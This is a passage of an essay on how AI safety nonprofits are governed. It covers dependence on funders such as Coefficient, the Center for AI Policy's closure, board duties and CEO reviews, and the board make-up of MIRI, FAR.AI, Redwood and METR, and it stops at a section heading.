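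Neither choice is clearly right, so the chief executive and the board have good reason to agree on a closing date before money gets tight. People who have put years into an organisation find it easy to believe that the funder is about to save it.

### Changing the leader without a vote

Only the board can dismiss the chief executive of an independent nonprofit. But suppose the main funder in the example tells the board's chair that it has lost confidence in the chief executive and won't renew the grant unless somebody else takes over. If the board refuses, it has 7.7 months to replace 70% of the organisation's income, while other donors wonder why the largest one left. The board's duty is to the organisation's purpose, so even members who think the chief executive is doing well may decide that the organisation is more likely to achieve that purpose under somebody else.

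A funder's question about leadership during a grant renewal could put pressure on a chief executive without any threat. The chief executive may hear a demand even if the funder meant only to ask. Hazell warns that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than its writer intended.

Julia Wise and Ozzie Gooen argue that a funder that provides most of an organisation's money has, in a sense, about as much power as the board, because it could force a change of leader by threatening to stop its grants. Their advice is for boards of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's funding. Some of these organisations got most of their money from Coefficient. Wise and Gooen consider dependence on one source a greater risk than having a member of the funder's staff on the board.

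A board member who works for a funder has one vote and the same legal duties as the other members. Colleagues may speak less freely in front of that person, and the funder may learn things that the organisation could not share with an outsider without legal risk. If that member resigned from the board, the funder would keep almost all its power, because that power comes from the grant. Gaining a second large funder would reduce that power much more than the resignation would.

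Wise and Gooen don't describe a case in which a funder forced out a leader. Such conversations are private, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence either way. They also say that neither Coefficient nor its grantees wanted this arrangement. Funders have reasons to avoid forcing out a chief executive, since they would be partly responsible for the next one and other grantees might become less frank about their problems.

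A funder's power can also keep a chief executive in office. If the main funder's support depends on its trust in the founder, a board that dismisses the founder may lose the grant.

AI safety organisations differ in how much they depend on a single funder. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers. Having several funders is safer than having one, but they are less independent than they look, because grantmakers at different funders advise one another on grants and Coefficient also advises dozens of other donors. If Coefficient's staff lose faith in a chief executive, some of those donors will probably hear about it.

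### How the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and drafted a bill that would have required licences for advanced AI. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for donations, writing that the centre's usual donors had not agreed to fund it and that it would have to shut down unless it found money within 30 days.

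The Center for AI Policy's appeal didn't raise enough money. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, its staff announced that the centre was closing "due to a lack of funding", although they still hoped that new donations might revive it. Thirty days is too short for most foundations to decide on a grant. Even the Astralis call, which was relatively quick, allowed eight weeks for a decision. By the time of the appeal, the centre could realistically hope for money only from individuals or from funders that already knew it well.

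A former member of staff tried to explain why the money had run out in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* (2025). Some of the reasons were internal. The centre hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The author had first expected to blame funders' general dislike of advocacy, but came to give more weight to the centre's own shortcomings after people who knew the funders said these were the main problem.

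The account also criticises the funders. By the author's estimate, less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and the major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Funders worry that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, so they demand more of advocacy groups than of research groups. Tax law also makes it harder for advocacy groups to raise money. Those that mainly lobby usually register under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so donors can't deduct their gifts and many foundations can't give at all.

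This is an insider's view, though an unusually self-critical one. The two explanations fit together because, if funders demand more of advocacy groups, those groups can fail over internal trouble that a research group might survive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the centre more than once, and the author knows of no funder that rejected it without at least a brief evaluation.

Arkose, which held calls with experienced machine learning professionals to interest them in AI safety, closed after applying to all the major funders of such work over the previous year, according to *Arkose is Closing*. Its staff had a short runway and little or no feedback, and decided against redesigning the programme to please funders. Apart Research also came close to closing. In 2025 it made an emergency appeal for about a year's costs, with 21 days to raise the money, according to *Why is Apart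 Research suddenly in dire need of funding*.

Chief executives have reason to delay such appeals. Staff who read that their employer may close start looking for other jobs, and donors may not want to give to an organisation that could close within a month.

### More money, and a different job

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as he discussed with Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

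AI safety nonprofits will get only part of this money, and not immediately. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders and staff may prefer other causes. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson reports that much of Anthropic's AI safety work will continue inside the company, while the fund allows other kinds of giving. METR's donation rule excludes gifts from Anthropic's staff.

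Funders already want more ambitious plans. Coefficient Giving says it now decides faster and supports grantees that want to do more, and its *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to start large new initiatives. A chief executive who used to explain how the organisation would survive another year may now have to explain what it would do with three times the money and who would manage the extra staff. The second question is hard to answer because senior managers are scarce. 80,000 Hours points out that a badly run organisation will squander new money.

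Raising money from newly rich employees is also different from applying to a foundation. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on wild animal welfare, told Pollard that he expects medium-sized donors to play an outsize role in animal advocacy. If the same happens in AI safety, chief executives will depend less on any one funder but will have to spend more time on donors. For example, replacing $5 million from one foundation would take fifty people giving $100,000 each, and somebody would have to keep in touch with all of them.

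These donors may also run out of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the real figure might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. Having five funders protects a chief executive less if all five depend on the same few companies.

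Rapid growth also leaves less time to react to the loss of a major funder, unless reserves grow too. Suppose the organisation in the earlier example doubles its budget to $10 million but still has $3.5 million in the bank. If it loses the funder that supplies 70% of its income, it runs a deficit of $7 million a year, and its runway falls from 12 months to six. If the cost of an orderly closure also doubles, to $2.5 million, the chief executive has about seven weeks to decide whether to close. The chief executive can best prevent this while negotiating the large grant, by asking for part of it as unrestricted reserves.

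## What is the board supposed to do, and what does it do?

A board can overrule its chief executive on anything, but its members know far less about the organisation than its staff do, so they have to decide which matters need their attention. *The Role of a Non-Profit Board* (Grayden, 2023) sorts a board's possible work into governance, advice and execution. Organisations differ widely in how much of each they expect from their boards.

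Stephen Robcraft's *Unweirding Boards* (2025) reports on conversations with about 30 founders, board members and staff of effective altruism organisations. Some boards mainly gave advice, some approved almost anything that management proposed, and some helped to run the organisation. Only a handful of organisations had made clear who decides what. Robcraft says this wasn't formal or representative research. He also works for a project that helps charities with their boards, so he may have heard from more people with board problems.

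### Great power, little engagement

Much of the advice for these boards starts from an essay that Karnofsky published in June 2022. He argues that work goes best when it has one owner, someone who has the power to make decisions, spends enough time on the work to make them well, is responsible for the result and faces consequences if it goes badly. A company's chief executive fits this description fairly well, but a nonprofit's board has the power and does not meet most of the other conditions.

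Board members may spend only a few hours a year on the job. The board is responsible for the organisation, but its members often haven't agreed who should look into a particular problem, so each may wait for another to act. A board that elects its own members is also accountable to almost nobody. Members may disagree about what counts as success, too. A company's board knows that it should increase the company's value, whereas MIRI's board has to judge whether moving money from research to campaigning has made society safer.

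Karnofsky has seen most boards either interfere in far too many decisions or approve whatever the chief executive suggests, even the choice of new board members. When he asks prospective board members how they would tell whether the chief executive was doing a good job, they tend to say they don't know and ask what he thinks.

He names no organisations, and more than half of his views come from boards he dealt with as a funder and didn't sit on. A funder has most reason to deal with a board when something is wrong, so he may have seen a disproportionate number of bad ones. BoardSource's *Leading with Intent*, an older survey of American nonprofits from 2014, mildly supports his view. Chief executives and board chairs gave their boards an average grade of B minus, which is mediocre given that the chairs were grading their own work.

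### What a board can't leave to the chief executive

Karnofsky thinks a board has four duties that it can't delegate. The most important is to judge the chief executive's performance. This matters more in a nonprofit than in a company, because a nonprofit whose chief executive is good at raising money can stay financially healthy while doing very little for its purpose.

A board also has to guard its own powers. A chief executive might propose a contract that gives an outsider a veto over some decisions, a transfer of assets to an affiliate that the board doesn't control, or a change to the bylaws. Such proposals can be sensible, but the board should scrutinize them because the chief executive's interests may differ from its own. The same applies to converting the nonprofit into a company, as Apollo Research chose to do in 2026.

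The third duty is to watch for risks of irreversible damage. A board can replace a chief executive who wastes a year, but if the organisation goes bankrupt, a successor will have nothing to run. Finally, the board must review its own work and choose its own members, because a chief executive who controls who joins the board is choosing the people who will judge them.

Karnofsky gives examples of what is serious enough for the board's attention:

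| Serious enough | Usually not serious enough |
|---|---|
| A financial decision that raises the chance of running out of money and closing by at least 10 percentage points | Arguably wasteful spending, or a runway somewhat shorter than at similar organisations |
| No audit, or weak financial controls that an auditor has pointed out, until there is a plan to fix them | Most other questions about financial controls |
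| No crisis plan at an organisation that could easily attract damaging publicity | A decision that might lead to a critical article but that the board member doesn't find unethical |
| Transferring about a third or more of the organisation's money or other assets to a body the board doesn't control | Setting up a foreign affiliate mainly to collect donations |
| Doubling or halving the staff | Smaller rounds of hiring or dismissals |

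Ten percentage points is a large rise. Suppose an organisation has a 20% chance of losing its main funder next year, and its reserves would get it through that loss half the time, so its chance of closing is 10%. If the chief executive spends the reserves on a new office, the organisation would close whenever the funder left. Its chance of closing rises to 20%, and the decision just meets the threshold. A real board would have to guess these figures, but even a rough guess can show that a $20,000 overspend doesn't deserve an hour of discussion and that the office does.

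The staffing threshold now matters a good deal in AI safety. The nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year clearly meets it, but LawAI's plan to grow by half in 2026 does not. Karnofsky suggests setting aside about an hour of full board time a year for major risks, and more whenever at least a third of the members think something is serious. An hour seems too little for an organisation that is doubling in size.

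He wants board members to stay out of the way on everything else, though they can still ask questions and offer opinions as long as the chief executive feels free to ignore them. He also recommends dividing the work, so that one member studies the accounts and another looks into a particular part of the chief executive's performance. The chair makes sure the board does its job. If the chair is an employee, a board member who doesn't work for the organisation should take that responsibility.

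*How to Structure a Non-Profit Board* (2025), a set of notes written while the Center for AI Policy was setting up its board, compares several views of what a board should do. BoardSource, which advises American nonprofits, wants boards to set the organisation's mission and oversee its finances in some detail. Michael Aird sees a board mainly as a source of advice and prestige. He puts most weight on choosing members who are very unlikely to misuse their legal powers, especially by replacing the chief executive for bad reasons. Karnofsky's main test is whether members would replace the chief executive when, and only when, that was best for the mission. A board chosen by Aird's standard is unlikely to remove a good chief executive, but it may also be slow to remove a bad one.

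### Green, yellow and red

In *Board and CEO transitions and other governance issues*, an interview with Gil, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman said that a board's attitude to its chief executive should be green, yellow or red at any given time.

- Green: The chief executive makes the decisions and the board advises. The chief executive still discusses very large decisions, such as selling the company, with the board first.
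- Yellow: The board has doubts about the chief executive. Its members must agree that they are in yellow, how long it will last, and what would move them back to green or on to red.
- Red: The board has decided that it needs a new chief executive. The current one may stay for a while and help look for a successor, or may leave the same day.

Hoffman's main warning is against staying in yellow indefinitely. Suppose three senior people leave an AI safety nonprofit within four months and the board starts to worry. It could agree in March to interview the remaining managers, ask the chief executive for a plan to fill the posts, and decide by the end of June. Without a deadline, the chief executive may spend a year seeking approval for decisions they used to make themselves, while board members keep finding more reasons to worry. A funder who senses the board's doubt may also delay a grant, which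 would further weaken the chief executive's position.

Karnofsky likes the rule but thinks it leaves out duties a board has even in green, such as choosing new members. Hoffman also thinks that, even in green, members should bring their most useful idea to each meeting and put it as a question, so that the chief executive can say it isn't a priority. But he was talking mainly about start-ups, whose boards often include investors with their own money at stake and expertise the company couldn't hire. A nonprofit can't count on that much effort from volunteers.

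The rule also depends on somebody noticing a problem. An inattentive board will stay in green however badly the chief executive is doing, so it needs a regular way to check.

### The yearly review

Many nonprofits have no formal process for reviewing their chief executive, according to Karnofsky. In the format he has seen most often, one board member interviews staff and writes a report. With goals agreed in advance and a private discussion at the end, a full review might go like this:

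1. At the start of the year, the board and the chief executive agree on a few goals and on how they will judge progress.
2. Near the end of the year, the board chooses one member to lead the review. This should be somebody who doesn't work for the chief executive.
3. The reviewer compares the organisation's results with the goals. The staff usually prepare this information, so the reviewer needs to question it.
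4. The reviewer interviews everyone who reports directly to the chief executive, and some people further down.
5. The reviewer writes a report on what the chief executive does well and could do better.
6. The board discusses the report without the chief executive and settles on a common view.
7. The chair or the reviewer tells the chief executive the result, and they agree on any changes and on the next year's goals.

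Some boards also use a questionnaire to assess the chief executive. The version in ASAE's *CEO Evaluation Report* (2025) uses a five-point scale. ASAE, an American association for people who run associations, developed it with BoardSource. ASAE warns that failing to assess a chief executive can lead to mistrust, continued poor performance and even departures. It supplies the assessment, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the reasoning is plausible. A chief executive who is never reviewed may learn of the board's doubts too late to respond to them.

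The interviews are the weak point because, as Karnofsky finds, staff are often reluctant to speak openly to a board member, even one who promises anonymity. The chief executive influences their pay and prospects, and in a team of five, almost any specific complaint will reveal who made it. The small size of the field makes this worse. Wise and Gooen point out that people may hesitate to criticise somebody with roles in several organisations, because they might later want a job or a grant from one of them.

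A reviewer can also misread honest answers. Two researchers may complain that the chief executive cancelled their project, and the reviewer, who spends a few hours a month on the organisation, has to work out whether that was a mistake. Results will not always settle the question either. A review of Redwood in mid-2022 might well have found an able team working hard on interpretability, some months before Shlegeris himself began to have doubts. Karnofsky thinks reviews are useful despite these limits. They probably work better for finding out whether somebody manages people badly than whether a research strategy is wrong.

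### Private meetings and a contact for staff

A closed session is a part of a board meeting that the chief executive and other employees don't attend. It lets members compare their impressions before anyone has to make an accusation. Karnofsky thinks many boards mistakenly ask whether anybody wants one. A member who says yes seems to be announcing a complaint, so people tend to say no. He recommends scheduling a closed session and holding it even if nobody has anything to raise.

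Closed sessions are harder to arrange when employees are on the board. At MIRI, a session without employees would exclude Soares and Yudkowsky, leaving at most three of the five members. If all three agreed, they would still be a majority of the board, but they would be deciding without two people who know MIRI's work especially well.

A staff liaison is a board member whose job is to talk to employees regularly, offer them confidentiality and learn how things are going. The liaison might hold office hours or come to staff events. Wise and Gooen add that junior staff can give the board a different picture from the one senior managers give. An employee is more likely to confide in someone they have met several times than in a stranger who interviews them once a year.

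Staff may take ordinary disagreements to the liaison in the hope of overturning a decision, and a chief executive who suspects this may become guarded with the board. The liaison can reduce these risks by listening without giving instructions and by sending routine complaints back to the manager concerned.

### A good meeting that set no direction

In *Who sets my org's agenda?*, David Manheim (2026) describes a board meeting at ALTER, a nonprofit he founded and runs. ALTER works on AI policy, biosecurity and technical AI safety. Most of the board came and had read the papers. Manheim presented the organisation's progress, funding, budget and plans. Members asked how work on standards would make a difference, had some doubts about working with organisations that don't share ALTER's aims, and suggested a few related projects.

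By the end, the board had not set any priorities. It had looked at the ones Manheim proposed without weighing them against alternatives. "What they mostly did was react", he writes. He doesn't think this is unusual, but he wondered whether a board is supposed to work that way.

The meeting went fairly well by Karnofsky's standard, because a board that is satisfied with its chief executive should mostly advise. Karnofsky would probably also have wanted the board to discuss how well Manheim was doing his job, but the account doesn't mention any such discussion.

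Manheim separates four things people mean by setting an agenda: coming up with ideas, choosing among them, setting limits, and answering for the result. He does most of the first two himself. Funders set some of the limits by restricting grants to broad areas, but he decides which grants to apply for and which projects to pursue within each area. The board comments afterwards. He therefore has a lot of control that nobody explicitly gave him. He doesn't mind that several people influence the strategy, but he worries that if it fails, everyone may be able to explain their own part while nobody is responsible for the whole.

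A commenter named Alene thought it was right for the chief executive to set the agenda, but suggested that the board sign a document giving Manheim that authority. Manheim replied that the board wasn't the cause of the uncertainty and that setting the direction was certainly his job. David Reinstein, another commenter, pointed out that board members are usually unpaid and have more pressing work elsewhere. He thought the full-time leader had to set priorities, while the board supplied information and checked whether the plans made sense.

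Manheim mostly agreed, but thought a board that only supervised its chief executive would waste its members' knowledge and wider views on strategy. In the local organisations he knows, such as synagogues and schools, leaders have to persuade the board before they change anything. He also doubted that a small organisation would have time for much board involvement.

He suspects the right answer depends on the organisation's main problem. In a research group, the hard part is choosing which questions to study, and the founder usually knows most about that. When an organisation delivers an established service, the main risks are operational, and a board can do more to set priorities. On this view, the board of a training programme such as MATS could reasonably take a larger part in strategy than the board of a research group such as Redwood.

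Alene's document would be worth having because it takes almost no effort to write and makes clear who answers for the strategy. But it wouldn't help anybody notice that the strategy had failed, and a board that only reacts to the founder's plans may be the last to find out. A board can improve its chances of noticing without devising its own strategy, by asking the chief executive to say in advance what result would make them drop a project, and then asking about that result a year later.

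### Do funders do the job as well?

At many AI safety nonprofits, a main funder can also hold the chief executive accountable by pressing for a change of leader, so Karnofsky goes too far in calling the board the only reliable source of accountability. The funder's grantmaker may have studied the organisation more closely than some board members have. The grantmaker can also compare it with similar groups, which a volunteer on a single board can't easily do.

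But a funder mostly looks closely when a grant is due, which may be only every two or three years, and it relies heavily on what the chief executive tells it. Staff who know of a problem have even more reason to keep it from a funder than from the board, because the organisation could lose its money and they could lose their jobs. A funder's main sanction is to refuse a grant, which harms everybody there, while a board can replace the chief executive and keep the organisation going.

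Funders are also less able to discipline an organisation that doesn't need their money. MIRI now has such large reserves that no single donor can put much pressure on its leaders for a while. As more money reaches the field, other chief executives may be able to replace a dissatisfied funder, which would make their boards more important.

Funders provide a second check, mainly on whether an organisation deserves more money. They are less well placed to judge whether it has the right chief executive. Both checks can fail if the board and a funder each assume the other has looked into a problem. Robcraft says one benefit of a good board is that nobody has to rely on funders to step in, possibly too late.

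### The time it takes, and when a light board is enough

Wise and Gooen think two hours a month is a sensible minimum for each board member once an organisation has about five full-time staff. A crisis or major transition may take much more. At two hours a month each, a board of five would spend 120 hours a year between them, or about three weeks of one person's full-time work. That is little time to supervise an organisation, though well above the few hours a year that Karnofsky describes.

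Staff spend time on the board too. One organisation with more than 40 staff told Wise and Gooen that coordinating its board might take 20 hours a month, and another of similar size estimated about six. The lower estimate includes about 20 hours per meeting for writing papers and answering questions, 10 hours for members joining and leaving, and three hours a year for conflict-of-interest and other forms, but not the time spent preparing the budget. Those figures fit a board that meets about three times a year. At 20 hours a month, staff would spend twice as much time on a five-member board as its members did.

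Some chief executives feel they get little from their boards in return. One told Robcraft that the relationship was "very one-sided": he or she spent a lot of time answering questions and got very little value back. Robcraft also cites a study of leadership turnover by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. In it, 60% of executive directors who hadn't founded their organisation agreed that their board wasn't supportive enough. Other leaders told him that a good board gave them peace of mind, because someone else was watching the organisation's direction.

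Some decisions that concern the board don't need a vote. Wise and Gooen report that an objection window often works well for busy boards. The chief executive tells members about a planned decision and goes ahead unless somebody objects by a certain date. This method is quick, but silence may mean only that nobody read the message, so the method isn't suitable for a decision that could destroy the organisation.

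Karnofsky thinks that a one-year-old nonprofit with three employees probably shouldn't put much energy into building a great board. It can manage with two or three people whom the founder trusts, preferably because they would dismiss the founder if they had to. He suggests asking what the worst outcome would be if the board paid no attention. If the worst outcome is a modest budget badly spent, a board like this is enough.

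The risk is keeping a light board for too long. Founders of more established organisations often told Robcraft that they should have put more effort into governance earlier, and Robcraft thinks many people underestimate the dangers of too little governance. A good time to reconsider the board would be when an organisation reaches five staff, wins a grant much larger than any before, or plans to double in size.

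A small AI safety group may be able to do harm out of proportion to its budget, so size alone can be a misleading guide to how much attention it needs from its board. Three people who test an AI company's unreleased models could leak confidential information, and three lobbyists could turn a legislator against a whole set of proposals. By Karnofsky's own test, a lobbying group such as the Center for AI Policy needs an attentive board even while it is small.

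## Who sits on these boards?

A board is more likely to notice that a chief executive is failing, and to act, if some of its members don't depend on that person. Form 990 gives a rough measure of this for American nonprofits, because organisations that file the full form state how many voting board members they have and how many are independent. Broadly, an independent member isn't on the payroll, earns no more than $10,000 a year from the organisation as a contractor, and has no significant business with it, personally or through family. A founder who has left the staff or a major donor can count as independent.

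MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, lists five voting board members, three of them independent. Yudkowsky and Soares are employees. The other three, Blake Borgeson, Anna Salamon and Edwin Evans, are unpaid and each spend about an hour a week on board work. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists Evans as a major supporter. His gifts don't affect whether he counts as independent on the form, and they may make him a more attentive supervisor, since some of the money was his.

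### Eight boards compared

Some organisations publish only part of this information, so several figures in the table are minimums. "None known" doesn't rule out an undisclosed tie.

| Organisation | Members | Staff or founders | Chief executive has a seat | Present or former staff of a large funder | Members with seats on other boards in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (end of 2024) | 5 | 2 | No | None known | Possibly Soares, in 2023 |
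| FAR.AI (undated) | 5 | 2 | Yes | None known | Gleave, on three others |
| Redwood Research (end of 2024) | 3 | 2 | Yes | None known; two had left since 2023 | None known |
| METR (2024 to 2026) | 2 to 4 known | 1 to 3 | Probably | None known | Gleave |
| Epoch AI (undated) | Apparently 4 | At least 1 | Not clear | At least 1 | Cotra, until 2024 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2024) | At least 4 | 2 | Yes | Not clear | Not clear |
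| Center for AI Safety (2024) | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear |
| Partnership on AI (undated) | At least 17 | Not clear | Not clear | At least 1 | Not clear |

The three boards with complete member lists have three to five members each, and staff or founders hold at least two seats on each. On FAR.AI's five-member board, they are the co-founders, Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, according to *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. The two can block a decision if one of the other three members votes with them.

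Redwood's founders are in a stronger position. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists three directors at the end of 2024: Shlegeris, the chief executive; Nate Thomas, who chairs the board; and Ammon Bartram. Thomas co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years, and now heads Constellation, an AI safety research centre, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*. Redwood paid him nothing in 2024, so he could count as independent on Form 990. But Bartram could not have dismissed Shlegeris without the vote of Thomas, Shlegeris's co-founder.

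Sources disagree about who sits on METR's board. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists Beth Barnes, Emma Abele and Rajiv Dattani as board members. ProPublica gives those three only their staff titles and lists Gleave as the director. METR's profiles confirm that Abele and Gleave have been on the board. Databases often don't distinguish officers from board members, which probably explains the difference.

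Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Jaime Sevilla and María de la Lama appear to be the board of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists them separately from its other staff and advisers. Both founders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, were on its board in 2024, according to its *Our Team*, and one of them, Angus Mercer, was chief executive. For the Center for AI Safety, Lucidodata lists an executive director, another paid "director" and two unpaid people, who may be outside board members.

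Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, charities and academics, has a very different board. Its *Our Team* lists employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as academics and people from civil liberties groups and foundations. A small group of friends could not easily control such a board. But METR assesses AI companies and won't accept donations from their employees, so it could hardly let those employees supervise its assessments. On a board of 17, each member can also more easily assume that somebody else is paying attention.

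### What the records leave out

Public records are often out of date. An officer signed MIRI's filing for 2024 in November 2025, so a board member who joined in January 2025 might not appear on a form for almost two years. Charities must also report their largest donors to the tax authorities, but they can remove the names from the public copy. Outsiders know that Evans gave money to MIRI because MIRI chose to thank him publicly.

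A person's other board seats can be hard to establish. Civic Intelligence's *NATE SOARES* lists someone of that name on the board of the Center for AI Policy in 2023, but the site matches people by name alone and warns that it may combine different people.

The full form includes questions about family and business ties between officers, written conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, and whether independent people approved the chief executive's pay. The answers are useful but concern procedures, so an outsider can't learn from them whether two members are close friends, who usually speaks first, or whether anybody has ever voted against the chief executive. Nor does the number of independent members show whether a board will argue or do whatever the founder wants.

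### Professional skill or commitment to the mission

Many of the people Wise and Gooen consulted wanted board members with experience in fields such as finance or law. An accountant is more likely than a researcher to notice that most of the bank balance is restricted. People who work outside AI safety also have less reason to worry about offending a future employer or funder.

However, the largest decisions at an AI safety nonprofit often depend on beliefs about AI. An accountant could have told MIRI's board whether it could afford to move money from research to outreach, but not whether doing so would make anybody safer. A nonprofit can hire an accountant or a lawyer when it needs one, but board members have to vote on replacing the chief executive themselves.

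Wise and Gooen find this choice difficult and don't settle it. They think how much expertise a board can attract depends on the organisation's size and contacts. For a board of five, one member who can question a budget and knows when to call a lawyer seems a reasonable minimum. The others can be people who understand the work, provided they are also willing to dismiss whoever runs the organisation.

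FAR.AI has found outside board members who know how to run an organisation and presumably already believe that AI safety matters, but they come from the same small field as the people they supervise. Sawyer Bernath led the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative from 2019 to 2024 and is now operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Sawyer Bernath*. Bri Treece was chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety before she co-founded Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, according to *Bri Treece*.

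### Employees with a vote

An employee on the board reports to the chief executive, who reports to the board. For this reason, Wise and Gooen weakly recommend against giving employees a vote. They make an exception for the chief executive, who they think can reasonably have a seat, perhaps without a vote. Other staff can attend meetings to explain the finances or operations.

MIRI does nearly the reverse. Its chief executive has no vote, but its president and its head researcher do. When MIRI made Yudkowsky chair in 2023, it said this better reflected the weight his views already had in its strategy. Putting real influence on the record has some merit, since donors and new staff then know who has it. But a board seat can also make that influence last longer, because a member keeps his vote until his term ends or the board removes him, even if his colleagues no longer find him persuasive.

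Pay creates an obvious conflict of interest. Yudkowsky earned about $600,000 in 2024, roughly two and a half times as much as Bourgon, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Only the board's three outside members can set his salary or Soares's without deciding their own pay or a fellow employee's.

Employees on a board know things a volunteer can't learn in an hour a week, and they may be the only members able to tell the others that the chief executive's account is incomplete. This is a good argument for having them attend board meetings, but a weaker one for giving them a vote. English charity law limits the employment of trustees, which makes it harder for founders to have both a salary and a vote, but these limits don't apply to a nonprofit company that isn't a registered charity.

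### Funders' staff on the board

Funders outside effective altruism fairly often put an employee on a grantee's board, and Wise and Gooen give the Ford Foundation as an example. A funder may refuse to support an organisation whose workings it can't understand, so a board seat may make the grant possible by giving the funder access to confidential legal advice.

Wise and Gooen suggest that the other members have a private channel or occasionally meet separately, because discussion may be less candid with a funder in the room. This may work for general worries about the organisation, but it's less convincing as a way to discuss the funder, since the funder's employee will know about the meetings.

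Redwood once had closer ties of this kind. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, was Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and remained a director until November 2023. Cotra, whose question led to Redwood's research on AI control, was a director until August 2024. Her question shows how useful an informed funder can be, but she could have asked it without a board seat.

### One person, several organisations

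Gleave runs FAR.AI and sits on its board, and he is also on the boards of METR, the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave*. Kidd, who runs MATS, is also on the London Initiative for Safe AI's board. Paul Christiano was on METR's board while he ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. He was also a director of Redwood until June 2023.

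Board members who also work at other AI safety nonprofits can compare one organization's problems with another's. If METR struggles to hire engineers, Gleave can say whether FAR.AI has the same trouble, and so whether the problem is with METR or the job market. A board can also find out how a candidate for a seat has behaved on other boards, which is better evidence than an interview.

But both METR and FAR.AI receive money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A METR director who sees its fundraising plans learns something useful to a rival applicant, even if he never means to use it. Wise and Gooen point out that people with several roles have to remember what they may share in each, and owe loyalty to organisations whose interests can diverge. After changing jobs, they can also end up supervising someone who supervises them elsewhere.

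Scandals can spread through the same connections. If one person disgraces himself, every organisation he helps to govern has a problem. If one of those organisations gets into trouble, he may have to step back from decisions at the others, possibly just when they need him.

Board members with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves, but this works badly on a small board. Suppose a board of five includes two employees and has to set the chief executive's pay. The employees withdraw, and so does a third member who works with the chief executive at another organisation. That leaves two people, and most boards need a majority of members to hold a valid vote. On a board of seven, the same withdrawals would leave four, which is still a majority. An organisation whose board members have many outside roles therefore needs a larger board, or at least some members with no other position in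 the field.

### Terms

Wise and Gooen recommend renewable fixed terms. When a term ends, both sides can ask whether the member is still a good fit, and letting a term lapse is much less awkward than asking a colleague to resign. Somebody who was very helpful to three founders may have little to offer once the organisation has grown to a staff of forty.

MIRI's filings list Evans and Yudkowsky in every year from 2014 to 2024, Salamon in 2015 and every year since 2017, and Borgeson every year since 2018. MIRI's annual spending grew almost sevenfold over those ten years, and its main activity changed. The board members' long service may have helped MIRI make that change, because they knew why it had started its earlier research and had followed that work for years. It also means that the people judging the new strategy had approved the old one. The filings don't show whether board members serve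 fixed terms that the board keeps renewing.

Redwood's board, by contrast, lost Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra within 14 months. By the end of 2024, it depended mostly on Thomas and Shlegeris for knowledge of the years before Shlegeris became chief executive. Staggered terms, which end in different years, make it less likely that several members will leave close together, although they can't stop people from resigning.

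A strict limit on the number of terms would force out good members when replacements are hard to find. Renewable terms avoid this, but a chief executive who influences renewals can get rid of a critic without anyone having to give a reason. The outside members should therefore decide whose terms are renewed.

### Pay

American nonprofits may pay their board members, but few do. An English charity can pay its trustees if it has explicit authority, though this is rare. Wise and Gooen slightly overstate the restriction when they say that payment isn't allowed in the UK.

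Rethink Priorities began paying board members in the hope that busy people could then give the work more time. Gooen would like more American organisations to consider it. The cost is small compared with what these organisations spend. Three outside members each working five hours a month at $100 an hour would cost a total of $18,000 a year, or about 0.2% of METR's 2024 spending. A chair could reasonably expect members paid at that rate to read the board papers and interview staff.

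Pay also gives a member a reason to stay on good terms with whoever controls reappointment. Reasonable board fees don't end a member's independent status on Form 990, but a member who relied on them would be less independent in practice. US federal law protects volunteers from some lawsuits, but a board member paid more than $500 a year normally loses that protection. Wise and Gooen think boards, paid or unpaid, should have directors' and officers' insurance, which covers legal claims over members' decisions.

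### Open recruitment

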